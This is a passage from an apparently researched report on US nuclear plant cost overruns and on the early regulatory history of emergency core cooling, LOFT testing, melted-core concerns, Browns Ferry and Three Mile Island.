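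Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs across 107 American plants rose by 115 percent with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity, which they call a learning rate of minus 115 percent. Their formula relates cost only to the total capacity built, which grew over time, so the rate also includes the effects of everything else that changed in those years, such as wages and rules. Mooz estimated the yearly increase and the effect of experience separately. Both results can be correct if builders learned from experience while other changes raised costs faster.

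Whether a utility benefited from the builder's growing experience may have depended on who managed construction. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a federal study of 67 reactors, including 18 where the utility managed construction itself. Those 18 cost 35 percent less than the others, and only they became significantly cheaper as the builder gained experience. At the other plants, the outside construction manager may have kept the savings. It is also possible that only the most capable utilities tried to manage construction themselves.

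Mooz acknowledged that he had not identified what drove the yearly increase. After allowing for his other factors, he found that neither the time a utility spent waiting for a permit nor the time it spent building had a significant effect on cost, which conflicts with what Bupp and Derian's team had found about permits. The calendar year stands in for everything that changed with time, including the growth in rules, wages, plant size and crews' workloads between 1966 and 1976. These effects are hard to separate in a sample of a few dozen plants.

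Later studies have covered more plants but have not always examined causes. Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, calculated what electricity from 99 reactors had cost as it left the plant. They used the results mainly to check new forecasts, some of which again put construction cost and time far below the historical median.

Mixing estimated and actual costs can also hide a trend. Komanoff criticized a study by Lewis Perl, a consultant to utilities, for combining the actual costs of plants finished through 1977 with utilities' estimates for plants due as late as 1985. The estimates were too low, so the rise in costs seemed to be leveling off.

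### Whether rules and immature designs are separate causes

Some of the overrun can be attributed to either the regulator or the industry alone, though people arguing over regulation often assume that all of it can. The environmental statements that followed Calvert Cliffs would have been necessary however well engineers understood the reactor. The AEC's requirements of 1971 to 1973 for things like water intakes and noise control, which added an estimated $12 million per plant, also had little to do with immature reactor designs.

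Many safety rules addressed problems that engineers and reviewers found in plants already under construction. A new review of emergency cooling in 1971, for instance, led to changes costing about $4 million at a typical reactor. One could attribute that cost to regulation, since the AEC ordered the changes, or to immature technology, since the industry had sold the plants before settling how the cooling systems should work.

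The timing of a rule also affects its cost. Suppose stronger pipe supports cost $1 million if engineers include them in the original drawings, and $4 million if a crew has to tear out finished work to install them. The extra $3 million is the cost of introducing the rule after construction has started. At the end of 1970, 58 American reactors had construction permits but had not yet entered commercial operation, so a late discovery could require expensive changes at dozens of sites. If the makers had followed Karl Cohen's advice to learn from each size before selling the next, fewer plants would have been exposed to such changes. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that a new generation of reactors could easily incorporate the changes that had been costly to make in existing ones.

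Rules and incomplete designs may therefore have multiplied each other's effects. If so, their separate shares of the overrun need not add up to 100 percent, because removing either one could have prevented much of the same overrun. This also makes Montgomery and Quirk's division at 1970 less clear. They may be right that new requirements dominated after that year, but those requirements were so expensive partly because of how many plants had been ordered before then and what state those plants were in.

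Rules alone also don't explain why costs varied so much among plants built at the same time. The Office of Technology Assessment found that costs among plants nearing completion in 1983 ranged from $840 per kilowatt at Duke Power's McGuire station, in North Carolina, to about $3,500 at Shoreham, on Long Island, though the same federal agency licensed both. Location explains some of the difference, since building in the Northeast cost 30 to 40 percent more, and so does the utility's experience, but the range was fourfold, which suggests that management also accounts for a good deal of it.

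Forsyth and colleagues examined a narrower gap, between the best American projects and the typical one, by comparing cost models of a 1,144-megawatt reactor opening in 1987. In the models, the typical plant cost 74 percent more before interest and took 98 months to build, compared with 72 for the best. With interest, the difference came to $1.31 billion. They attributed 48 percent of this difference to rework, 30 percent to low productivity on the site, 18 percent to financing and 4 percent to late supplies. They also attributed 36 percent of the rework to the regulator, so regulatory rework would account for about 17 percent of the difference.

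That share depends heavily on their assumptions. They chose plausible scores for the skill of the designers and builders, calculated how much rework those scores implied, and attributed the rest to the regulator, which they held responsible for incomplete designs. But a utility could also have caused some of that rework by starting construction before its engineers had finished the drawings. And since both models describe plants of 1987, comparing them does little to show how much the rules had raised the cost of even the best projects since 1967.

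Better data would have to come from the change orders, which authorized and priced each change of plan during construction. Researchers could collect these orders from several dozen plants and record the date and cost of each change, how much finished work the crew had to remove, and whether the change came from a new rule, a fault discovered at another plant, a missing drawing or a late delivery. They could then compare plants that were at different stages when the same rule took effect. If the rule cost little at plants still being designed and a great deal at those half built, most of the expense would have come from building too early. If it cost about the same at both, the rule itself would be the main cause.

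General Electric's and Westinghouse's accounts, if they survive, would show what the thirteen turnkey plants cost to build and in which years the overruns occurred. Large overruns before 1967 would mean that the makers' prices were too low from the start. If most of the overruns came later, Westinghouse's explanation that labor and licensing costs rose unexpectedly would be much stronger.

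## What was known about accidents in large reactors when they were sold

In 1966, as the rush of orders began, the AEC's advisers warned that if the cooling failed in a large reactor, the fuel might melt through the containment, the structure that everyone had counted on to hold the radioactive material. Nobody had tested what would happen. The AEC ordered changes to emergency cooling in 1971 to address the problem. Some see this history as evidence that reactors were sold before enough was known about their safety, while others see engineers relying on judgment and safety margins as they usually do.

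### Heat after shutdown

Control rods can stop fission in a reactor within seconds by absorbing neutrons, but the unstable atoms that fission leaves behind keep giving off heat as they decay. Walker puts this decay heat at about 7 percent of the reactor's previous power just after shutdown. The heat falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

A more powerful reactor has more decay heat to remove. The ACRS's *Report on Dresden Nuclear Power Station* (1966) gives the planned thermal power of Dresden 3, a General Electric plant in Illinois, as 2,255 megawatts. Thermal power is the heat the core produces, roughly three times the plant's electrical output. Decay heat at seven percent of that power would be 158 megawatts, enough to boil away about 4 tonnes of water a minute. The first Dresden reactor, with a quarter of the electrical output, would have produced about 40 megawatts at the same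 stage.

Pumped water normally carries this heat away. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks, the water around the fuel escapes, and the fuel heats up unless an emergency core cooling system quickly replaces the water. Westinghouse worked out a timetable of what would happen if no water reached the core at Indian Point 2, the plant it was to supply to Consolidated Edison on the Hudson River. It presented the timetable to an ACRS subcommittee in June 1966 (Gaske, 1966, *Minutes of Indian Point 2 Subcommittee Meeting*).

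| Time after the break | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds | The cooling water has finished rushing out |
| 145 seconds | The first part of the core melts |
| 575 seconds | The bottom of the reactor vessel is dry |
| 2,300 seconds (38 minutes) | Molten fuel melts through the vessel |

The containment would then be the last barrier, and it could fail in several ways. The fuel might melt through the concrete floor and sink into the ground, which engineers called the "China syndrome." Molten fuel might fall into water and cause a steam explosion. The metal tubes that held the fuel could react with steam to make hydrogen, which might also explode.

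Reviewers worried less about containment failing when plants were small. In 1957 the ACRS wrote in *Dresden Nuclear Power Station* that the first Dresden reactor's containment would hold the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident the reactor's owner thought plausible. The committee's chairman, McCullough (1959), told the AEC that the containment and a well-designed emergency cooling system would adequately protect the public. Even in 1964 and 1965, when scientists updated the AEC's study of a worst-case accident, they imagined a large release happening because someone had left a containment door open.

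Large plants were different, Walker explains, partly because they produced more decay heat and partly because the makers had not enlarged the containment in proportion to the reactor. As a result, reviewers could no longer treat the containment as a separate defense that would work even if the cooling failed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that emergency cooling fails in one loss-of-coolant accident in 100, and that the containment fails in one in 100 for unrelated reasons. Both will fail in only one accident in 10,000. But if a melted core always breaches the containment, a release will follow one accident in 100, which is a hundred times as often, even though the cooling system is just as reliable.

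### What the experiments had covered

The AEC had sponsored safety experiments since the early 1950s, many of them at its testing station in Idaho, but the best-known series, the Special Power Excursion Reactor Tests (SPERT), dealt mainly with sudden surges in power. Starting in 1955, researchers made the power of test reactors surge, sometimes far enough to destroy the core. The results were reassuring. *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site, explains that when the water in a reactor turns to steam, it becomes too thin to slow the neutrons, so the chain reaction stops by itself. The core still produces decay heat after that, however, and the SPERT tests offered little guidance on a core that had lost its coolant.

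Researchers at the Oak Ridge and Brookhaven national laboratories melted fuel samples of no more than 30 grams to see which radioactive materials escaped and where they went. A power reactor contained tons of fuel, which would lose heat through its surface much more slowly than a small sample, so these tests could not show how a melted core would behave. One member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) told his colleagues privately that much of the safety research was a "man-sized boondoggle". Another, Theos Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the research was about ten years out of date.

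In 1963 Stanley Szawlewicz, who headed the AEC's safety research branch, acknowledged that engineers often designed safety equipment without fully understanding the accident it was meant to control. That year the Idaho station's contractor began a $19.4 million program to build the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor, a 50-megawatt pressurized-water reactor with its own containment. Researchers planned to simulate the break of an 18-inch pipe, cut off the normal cooling, leave the emergency sprays off and let the core melt. They would still have had to extrapolate from the results to commercial reactors, since Dresden 3's thermal power was to be 45 times LOFT's.

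The ACRS considered LOFT essential, but the schedule kept slipping.

| Date of estimate | What the AEC expected |
|---|---|
| 1963 | Test reactor ready by 1965 |
| January 1964 | Reactor finished in July 1966, meltdown test by the winter of 1968 |
| July 1965 | Meltdown test in April 1969 |

The later date partly reflected a decision to run two more years of supporting experiments, without which the final test would have been hard to interpret. But in July 1965 a panel of the General Advisory Committee, a group of prominent scientists and engineers who advised the AEC, complained that the delay would keep the results from helping to decide where to put reactors until the early 1970s, and asked the agency to speed up the work. Even the 1969 date proved far too optimistic, since Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility* dates the reactor's accident tests to 1978 through 1985.

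According to Walker, the AEC expected to spend $35.4 million on reactor safety research in fiscal year 1966, up from about $24 million three years earlier. LOFT's budget was to be $5.2 million, up from $1.2 million in 1964. The 1966 total was still only a little more than half the contract price of Oyster Creek. Milton Shaw, who directed the AEC's reactor development, said the agency could not afford everything that looked useful. In 1965 the AEC therefore formed a steering committee to decide which experiments mattered most. The committee met fourteen times between August and November without ranking the projects.

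In the meantime, the ACRS wanted simpler measurements. It wrote in its *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1965), sent that September, that engineers lacked the data from realistic cores they needed to calculate how quickly a core heats up after losing its coolant. It suggested running a SPERT reactor at power, draining it and recording the fuel's temperature, without letting the fuel melt. It also asked for theoretical studies of accidents in very large reactors.

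### The pressure vessel

The committee was then reviewing Dresden 2, a 715-megawatt plant considerably larger than any the AEC had licensed. Several members worried about the reactor's pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core and its cooling water. If the vessel broke open, emergency cooling might fail because the water would drain out. A violent break could also throw pieces of steel through the containment. Designers generally provided no protection against a sudden, large break because they thought it could not happen.

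Ordinary pressure vessels had an excellent safety record going back fifty years, and in 1963 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had published a code for building nuclear ones. But McCullough, a former chairman of the ACRS, pointed out in April 1965 that owners had kept ordinary vessels safe by regularly inspecting and repairing them, and that nobody was doing this for nuclear vessels. Neutrons from the core could also make the steel brittle, so that it might crack suddenly at temperatures where it would once have stretched. Larger reactors needed thicker vessels, and the ACRS was unsure how those would behave.

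David Okrent, a nuclear physicist on the committee, questioned General Electric about the consequences of a break in the pressure vessel. A company representative said the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one. The committee members disagreed about whether a complete break was possible. In a letter dated November 24, 1965, they approved Dresden 2, which was far from any large city. In a second letter with the same date, they wrote to the AEC about pressure vessels in general.

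In the second, *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), the committee agreed with the industry that a vessel was very unlikely to break badly enough to breach the containment, and it saw no undue hazard to the public. But it expected reactors to become larger, more numerous and closer to cities, so it recommended better inspection, a cooling system that would work even if the vessel broke, and containments that flying steel could not pierce. If a design could not rule out a breach, the committee said it should include some other way to prevent a large release.

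The AEC released the letter with a statement of its own, which it had never done before. The agency promised to consider the recommendations promptly and said it would keep judging each plant individually. Industry officials were openly hostile. One complained that companies always had to prove their claims while the committee could "just think, opine". A spokesman for Babcock & Wilcox, which made reactor vessels, said the possibility of a massive failure was now zero.

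Other critics accused the ACRS of not trusting engineering judgment. Early in 1965 the committee had made a similar complaint about the AEC's regulatory staff, who had opposed the Bodega Bay reactor partly because nobody could test its protection against earthquakes. The committee had argued that engineers could not test every new feature and had to rely on physics and "properly verified engineering principles". Its request for better inspection of pressure vessels was consistent with that argument, since inspection was one way to verify that the principles held. The committee also did not want to stop licensing while the AEC and the industry worked on the problem.

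The AEC's staff went on to require vessels that owners could inspect after the plant opened, and wrote stricter standards for building them. By July 1968 the ACRS thought manufacturers had made substantial progress, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the risk was already zero in 1965. The committee saw less progress on designing plants to survive a break.

### The melted core

Theos Thompson expected Dresden 3 to be easy to review because it was identical to Dresden 2. But when the committee met with Commonwealth Edison and General Electric in June 1966, members asked what would happen if the core melted, and neither company had a satisfactory answer. The committee put off its decisions on Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2.

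General Electric had no way to control a melted core and relied on preventing one. Westinghouse argued that water around the bottom of the vessel would cool the steel enough to keep molten fuel inside, even though its own timetable for an accident without cooling had the fuel melting through the vessel in 38 minutes. Westinghouse assumed that 60 percent of the core had melted and that decay heat had fallen to 2 percent of full power. That was about 55 megawatts at Indian Point 2, of which the molten part would produce about 33. Gaske recorded that Westinghouse had no experimental evidence that heat could pass through the vessel that fast.

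The AEC's regulatory staff assumed that the core would melt when estimating how much radioactive material an accident would release, but ignored what the molten mass might do to the containment when judging whether the containment would hold. R. S. Boyd, one of the staff's reviewers, admitted to the subcommittee that this was inconsistent.

The subcommittee also asked about emergency plans. Consolidated Edison had talked to the state police about evacuating people but had never tested its procedures for a major accident, because it feared bad publicity.

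Both makers improved their designs over the summer. General Electric added a system to flood the core of Dresden 3 with water and agreed to make equivalent changes at Dresden 2. Westinghouse offered a "core catcher" for Indian Point 2, a water-cooled steel tank, lined with heat-resistant material, that would sit under the reactor vessel and catch molten fuel. Westinghouse did not regard the tank as a proven safeguard, and the ACRS later agreed that the plant did not need it.

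On August 16, 1966, the ACRS approved both plants. It noted in its *Report on Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (1966) that this was the largest reactor yet considered for a license and that its emergency cooling systems needed to deliver more water. It wanted to review the final design before the utility made "irrevocable commitments" to building those parts. At Dresden 3, the ACRS thought emergency cooling would very probably prevent a meltdown after a pipe broke, but it pointed out that these systems were still under development and that a single cause might disable more than one of them. It therefore asked the utility to make a broken pipe even less likely. It expected the designers to resolve all these matters during construction.

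The members had agreed to these approvals on the understanding that the committee would also send the AEC a letter about melted cores in general. Their draft called for better emergency cooling and for designs that could withstand a melted core even if the cooling failed. They wanted both to reach "a high state of development" within two years.

The committee showed the draft letter to the AEC first, and on September 8 the commissioners asked the committee not to send it. They thought the public might misunderstand it, and Seaborg feared it could harm the industry. Some people were already opposing Indian Point 2. Seaborg proposed a task force to study the problem instead, and the committee agreed. Some members, who had supported the approvals because they expected the letter to go out, protested strongly. Others thought a task force was a good idea and worried that acting hastily would help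 critics who called the committee overcautious.

Less than a month later, on October 5, fuel melted at the Enrico Fermi plant in Michigan. Two pieces of zirconium had come loose and blocked the flow of coolant, partly melting two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies. The accident did not seriously threaten the public, and its technical lessons for other plants were limited because Fermi was a small, experimental type of reactor cooled by liquid sodium. But it showed that a safety feature could cause an accident, since the reactor's designers had installed the zirconium pieces to limit the damage if fuel ever melted.

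On October 12, 1966, in another *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to start a "vigorous research program" on how large masses of molten fuel react with water and steam. The committee wanted to know whether the molten fuel would cause explosions, how it would lose heat and how radioactive material would escape. It also suggested testing actual spray and flooding systems under accident conditions. Two days later, by its own account, the AEC issued the construction permit for Indian Point 2.

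### Warnings and engineering judgment

This sequence is the best evidence that large reactors were sold before accidents in them were well understood. The AEC authorized the largest reactor it had ever considered, and in the same week its safety committee asked for basic research on what would happen if such a reactor melted. Utilities were ordering many more of similar size. The commissioners withheld the draft letter, so those buyers did not see the committee's fullest statement of the problem, although the published reviews of Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2 gave them some idea of it.

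In 1964 Herbert Kouts, then chairman of the ACRS, told Seaborg that safety equipment had to be "extraordinarily reliable" to justify building reactors closer to people. Emergency cooling for a large reactor could not yet meet that standard, because nobody had tested it under realistic conditions.

Reviewers who knew about these gaps still thought the plants were safe enough to build. Engineers rarely wait to build until they have tested a full-sized structure to destruction. They study the materials, test models, calculate the loads and add a margin for error. The early commercial reactors had also gone beyond earlier experience, and they had run without a major accident. In *Dresden Nuclear Power Station* (1960), the committee's chairman, Silverman, had warned that the first Dresden reactor was much larger than earlier boiling-water reactors.

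A safety margin is only useful, though, if engineers know roughly what they are guarding against. An engineer who knows the greatest load a beam will carry can make it twice as strong as necessary. But nobody knew how much heat or pressure a melted core would put on a containment, so nobody could say how much margin was enough. The good operating record did not settle this either, because a few small reactors could run for years without a serious accident even if such accidents were too common to tolerate among a hundred large ones.

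The approvals also depended partly on work that the makers had not yet done, so reviewers who called a plant safe were partly predicting that its designers would solve the remaining problems before it opened. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1969) later recalled that when it approved Dresden 2 in 1965, General Electric was still trying to confirm the basis of several features, including emergency cooling.

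The slow pace of research is easier to defend in 1965 than in 1966. Walker thinks the AEC's officials felt little urgency because they believed existing plants were safe and because they had few applications for new ones. By September 1966, when the commissioners asked the ACRS to withhold its draft, the rush of orders was well under way. The AEC could no longer assume that it would have answers before the country committed itself to large reactors.

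### Competition and the AEC's priorities

Before the boom began, a chapter on safety in *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1964), edited by Theos Thompson and J. G. Beckerley, explained that competition with coal and other fossil fuels was pushing designers to cut costs, build larger reactors, get more power from each core and move plants closer to cities. It warned that extrapolating to much larger plants raised "serious safety problems that are not easily answered". Getting more power from a core also meant running more of the fuel near its temperature limits, so more of it was likely to melt if something went wrong. The critic Elizabeth Hogan sent pages of the book to the Joint Committee, whose executive director, Conway (1967), forwarded them to the AEC with her questions about Indian Point 2.

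Prices were so close that the cost of safety equipment could easily affect a sale. The earlier comparison of coal and nuclear costs was decided by $10 per kilowatt, or about $7 million for a plant the size of Dresden 3. A maker that voluntarily built a much larger containment might have lost the order to a rival or to a coal plant. General Electric and Westinghouse competed hard with each other, but Thompson's book emphasizes competition with fossil fuels, which a reactor maker would have faced even if it had been the only one.

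The AEC's commissioners also worried about keeping reactors competitive with coal when they discussed the pressure-vessel letter with the ACRS. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the commissioners, Shaw and the Joint Committee resisted putting excessive costs on utilities because they feared the young industry would falter. Walker adds that the wave of orders in 1966 put the AEC staff under pressure to review applications quickly, just as the ACRS was asking harder questions.

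But competition does not explain LOFT's early delays. The test had already slipped to 1969 by July 1965, before the rush of orders, and the AEC was paying for the research, so the makers did not need to cut it to lower their prices. Walker's evidence suggests that the delays came from weak direction inside the agency. The commissioners took little interest in the steering committee's work and seemed to value safety research mainly as a way to get reactors into cities. The division in charge of the research was more interested in developing new types of reactor. The regulatory staff, who needed the results, worked in a separate office in Bethesda, Maryland, and had too little say in planning the experiments.

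The makers also accepted some expensive changes when they needed the committee's approval. General Electric improved the emergency cooling at Dresden 2 and 3 within a few months of the committee's questions. Both were turnkey plants, so the company probably paid for the work itself. Competition made makers less likely to add such equipment voluntarily, but reviewers could still get it by insisting.

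The AEC's priorities delayed the research, and competition made the delay more serious. If utilities had ordered only a few large reactors before 1969, a late LOFT meltdown test would have left fewer plants to change. Instead they ordered 68 reactors from 1966 through 1968, before the test was due even on the 1965 schedule. The AEC could have slowed the orders by refusing permits for reactors above a certain size until it had better evidence, a rule that would have applied equally to every manufacturer. But the agency wanted the industry to grow, and even the ACRS, which understood the gaps in the evidence best, did not ask for a halt.

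## Whether safety review caught up

In October 1966 the AEC set up a task force on emergency cooling, in place of the letter it had asked the ACRS to withhold. The agency wanted the findings in about two months but did not publish them until October 1967. Utilities ordered another 31 reactors that year. The task force was therefore studying plants that companies had already sold, and applying its findings would mean changing drawings, half-finished buildings or running reactors.

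### The task force on melted cores

William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, chaired the group. Six of the other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and institutes. According to Walker, they agreed that if a reactor lost its coolant and the emergency cooling failed, the core would probably breach the containment. They disagreed about how well anyone understood the emergency cooling. Ergen and a minority thought many of the draft's conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact" and considered dissenting, but decided against it when the others agreed to revise the text.

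The Ergen report was the first official public statement that containment might fail after a loss of coolant. The task force thought containment could fail within a few hours to a few days. It still judged, mainly from small laboratory experiments, that existing emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown. It recommended more research on cooling and stricter standards for pipes, pumps and valves. But it proposed only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could survive a melted core, although this was the question that had most worried the ACRS. The AEC published the report with a press release that did not describe its findings.

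The AEC's approach to safety had changed by then, though the agency never announced a new policy. Since reviewers could no longer count on the containment, they had to make sure the core did not melt. The agency told owners of older plants, some of which had "virtually no" emergency cooling, to study what the plants needed. Owners of plants under construction agreed to install larger cooling systems.

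### Getting water to a hot core

Designers planned for the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe carrying water to the core. In a pressurized-water reactor, the pressure then collapses, and most of the water flashes to steam and rushes out. Once the pressure falls low enough, tanks of water held under gas pressure empty into the reactor. Pumps then take over, drawing first from a storage tank and later from the water collected on the containment floor. In a boiling-water reactor, pumps spray water on the core from above and flood it from below.

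When a pipe breaks in a pressurized-water reactor, too little emergency water may reach the core even if the tanks hold enough. The water enters near the top of the vessel and has to run down a narrow gap along the wall before it can rise through the fuel. Steam escaping from the core may come up the same gap and sweep the water out through the broken pipe.

The fuel also had to keep its shape. Its metal tubes, called cladding, were mostly zirconium, which reacts with hot steam to produce hydrogen and more heat. The reaction leaves the metal brittle, so a tube might shatter when cold water hit it. Before that, a hot tube could swell and block the water channel next to it. If enough tubes broke or swelled, water could no longer flow between them. Engineers also worried that cold water might crack the hot steel of the pressure vessel.

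### The tests in Idaho

The AEC expected the LOFT reactor to settle much of this. In 1967 it changed the project's purpose from watching an uncooled core melt to testing whether emergency cooling would prevent melting. That was a more useful question, but the redesign brought construction nearly to a halt for two years. In September 1967 the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, planned the first tests with nuclear fuel for May 1971. By early 1970 the AEC expected to begin them in late 1974.

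Walker gives several reasons for the delay besides the redesign. Phillips managed the project poorly. Milton Shaw, the head of reactor development, insisted on strict quality standards for a reactor designed to undergo deliberate accidents. Funding was also limited, and Shaw favored the breeder, a reactor meant to make more fuel than it used. Spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while utilities were building the plants they had ordered in the boom.

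The reactor makers did not press for faster results from safety research. In 1968 their representatives told the Atomic Energy Commission that their designs were safe enough without major new research, and they complained that the agency studied accidents that would almost never happen. Raymond Fraley, executive secretary of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had written in 1967 that it was difficult to say "how much margin, if any, exists" in the safeguards.

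In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests in preparation for LOFT. They heated a model core electrically, let the water escape through a break, and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90 percent of it flowed out of the break without reaching the core.

The apparatus was a poor copy of a power plant. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had one coolant loop where a commercial reactor had two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. The tests showed that the methods engineers used to predict how emergency cooling would behave could be badly wrong, and those methods were the main evidence that the real systems would work. The tests did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant.

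Oak Ridge reported more bad news early in 1971. The makers had found that fuel tubes would swell by no more than 60 percent, but in Oak Ridge's tests the swelling could exceed 100 percent. The makers also held that cladding would survive below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but Oak Ridge found serious embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500 degrees or 35 minutes at 1,950.

Stephen Hanauer, a former ACRS chairman and then the regulatory staff's technical adviser, led a group that reviewed the results. He learned that the Idaho researchers had already taken the test model apart to build a better one, and that eight of the twelve people doing the work would lose their jobs without more money. He asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

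### Limits, hearings and a rule

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet until *The Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. On June 19, before Hanauer's group had finished, the agency issued interim criteria. An owner had to show by calculation that after the worst pipe break no cladding would exceed 2,300 degrees and no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam. The calculation also had to assume that all the coolant injected while the reactor was emptying, a quarter to a third of the supply, would be lost, as it had been in the Idaho tests.

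A reactor that could not meet these limits had to run at lower power, so that its fuel started cooler. The expected power cuts ranged from about 2 percent at Indian Point 2 to 7 or 8 percent at the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida. These modest cuts suggest one reason that review could partly catch up: regulators could compensate for some uncertainty by lowering a plant's power.

The criteria satisfied few people outside the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to challenge military uses of technology, said emergency cooling was likely to fail and called for a halt to new operating licenses. Some Oak Ridge researchers privately doubted that the 2,300-degree limit was low enough. In December 1971 the board considering Indian Point 2 said it lacked the information to grant a license.

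The AEC responded with a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor makers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, all of whom appeared before a board of AEC employees. According to *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, an online history of the dispute, the hearing took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

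The final rule, issued in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees and allowed steam to oxidize no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness. It also required the core to keep a shape that water could cool. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* explains that the two numerical limits were stand-ins for that broader aim, which the AEC stated separately in case the cladding failed in some way nobody had foreseen. Owners also had to use pessimistic assumptions in their calculations, such as 20 percent more decay heat than the standard estimate.

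The AEC used caution to make up for missing knowledge, and on the whole it seems to have been cautious enough. Chung and Garde (1979) quenched oxidized tubes and struck them with a pendulum, and found the limits conservative. But decades later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, proposed new limits because research had identified other ways that cladding could become brittle (*Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*).

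Testimony at the hearing about neglected research also damaged the AEC's reputation. In 1973 its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took light-water safety research away from Shaw's division and sought much more money for it. The next year Congress split the agency, giving regulation to the NRC and reactor development to a separate body. The AEC had been responsible for both when it licensed the reactors of the boom.

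### What LOFT found

LOFT had its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, almost ten years later than the AEC had expected in 1965. By then, Oyster Creek had been operating commercially for nine years. Researchers completed 43 tests, nuclear and nonnuclear, by the end of 1982. The results broadly supported the plants' designers. *ECCS Integrity Questioned* reports that the methods required by the 1973 rule proved conservative for large pipe breaks, so a real core should stay cooler than an owner's official calculation indicated.

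LOFT's small size limited what it could prove. An American Physical Society study group had examined the plans in 1975, and its summary appears in Physics Today's *Nuclear reactor safety*. LOFT had about one-sixtieth the power of a large commercial reactor, and its designers reduced the volume of water in proportion. But a vessel of the same shape with one-sixtieth the volume has about four times as much wall for each gallon of water, so the walls heat the water and slow its flow more than they would in a full-sized plant. The group therefore saw LOFT as a test of engineers' understanding, not as proof that emergency cooling would work in a commercial reactor. It added that nothing comparable existed for boiling-water reactors, the type General Electric had sold.

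The study group found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about safety, but it also found no complete quantitative basis for judging emergency cooling. One criticism that proved especially important was that reviewers spent most of their effort on a few standard accidents, such as a break in the largest pipe, and might be giving too little attention to other kinds.

### A small staff and a long list

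The AEC's regulatory staff grew about 60 percent, from 339 people in 1964 to 540 in 1971, but its work grew much faster. Walker reports that between 1965 and 1970 the staff increased by about half while its licensing and inspection cases increased by about 600 percent. That left roughly a fifth as many people per case. Presidents Johnson and Nixon both limited federal hiring, and Seaborg's personal appeal to Nixon in 1969 for more reviewers achieved little.

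The shortage lengthened reviews in these years and left some questions for later. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Status of Generic Items Relating to Light-Water Reactors* (1976) listed the safety questions that applied to many plants and counted 41 as resolved. Eleven from the committee's first list, issued in December 1972, were still open, including the effect of cold water on an old pressure vessel and the danger that one cause might disable several safety systems together.

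The committee explained that it had marked some questions "resolved" only administratively, with technical work still to come. One was what would happen if the control rods failed to shut down a reactor during a disturbance. The staff considered nine questions resolved that the committee did not. Meanwhile the plants kept running, and reviewers dealt with the open questions one plant at a time.

### A candle and a stuck valve

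One of the open questions had already led to a serious accident. On March 22, 1975, a worker at Browns Ferry, the plant whose example had led so many utilities to order reactors, was using a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables when the flame ignited the foam sealing a hole in the wall. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged some 1,600 cables, including those that controlled unit 1's emergency core cooling systems. Operators used other pumps, not designed for this purpose, to keep the core covered with water, and no significant radiation escaped.

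This was the kind of shared failure the ACRS had warned of at Dresden 3. Browns Ferry had several cooling systems, but their cables ran close together. After the fire, the NRC wrote detailed rules on separating and protecting cables, which owners had to apply to plants already in service. The plant had enough spare equipment to survive, as defenders can point out, but the operators had to improvise to save the core after the systems debated at such length in the hearing had failed.

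The accident at Three Mile Island on March 28, 1979, began with a minor fault in a three-month-old Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and stuck, so water kept escaping through a small opening rather than a broken main pipe. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut the flow back because an instrument appeared to show too much water in the system. Much of the core was uncovered for hours, and about half of it melted.

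Reviewers had neglected this kind of accident, and the industry had seen a warning of it. *ECCS Integrity Questioned* recounts that a similar reactor had been through nearly the same sequence eighteen months earlier, at low power and without serious damage. Bert Dunn, a safety manager at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memorandum explaining how operators should respond, but it never reached the people running Three Mile Island.

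Even so, the containment held, and very little radioactive material escaped. About 20 tons of molten fuel flowed to the bottom of the reactor vessel and did not melt through it. Hydrogen burned inside the containment and sharply raised the pressure, which the large building withstood. Events went much better than in Westinghouse's 1966 timetable for Indian Point 2, but that timetable assumed the core got no water, and the operators at Three Mile Island eventually restored the flow. The accident therefore showed that a melted core need not breach containment, though it left open what would happen if cooling never returned.

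The EPRI Journal (1980), published by the utilities' research institute, rejected the belief that the country had narrowly escaped a catastrophe at Three Mile Island. It also described the industry's response, including a new center for analyzing accidents and an institute to improve how plants were run. A presidential commission was harsher. It blamed the plant's owner, its suppliers and the NRC as well as the operators, and called for better training and control rooms.

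### A smaller containment

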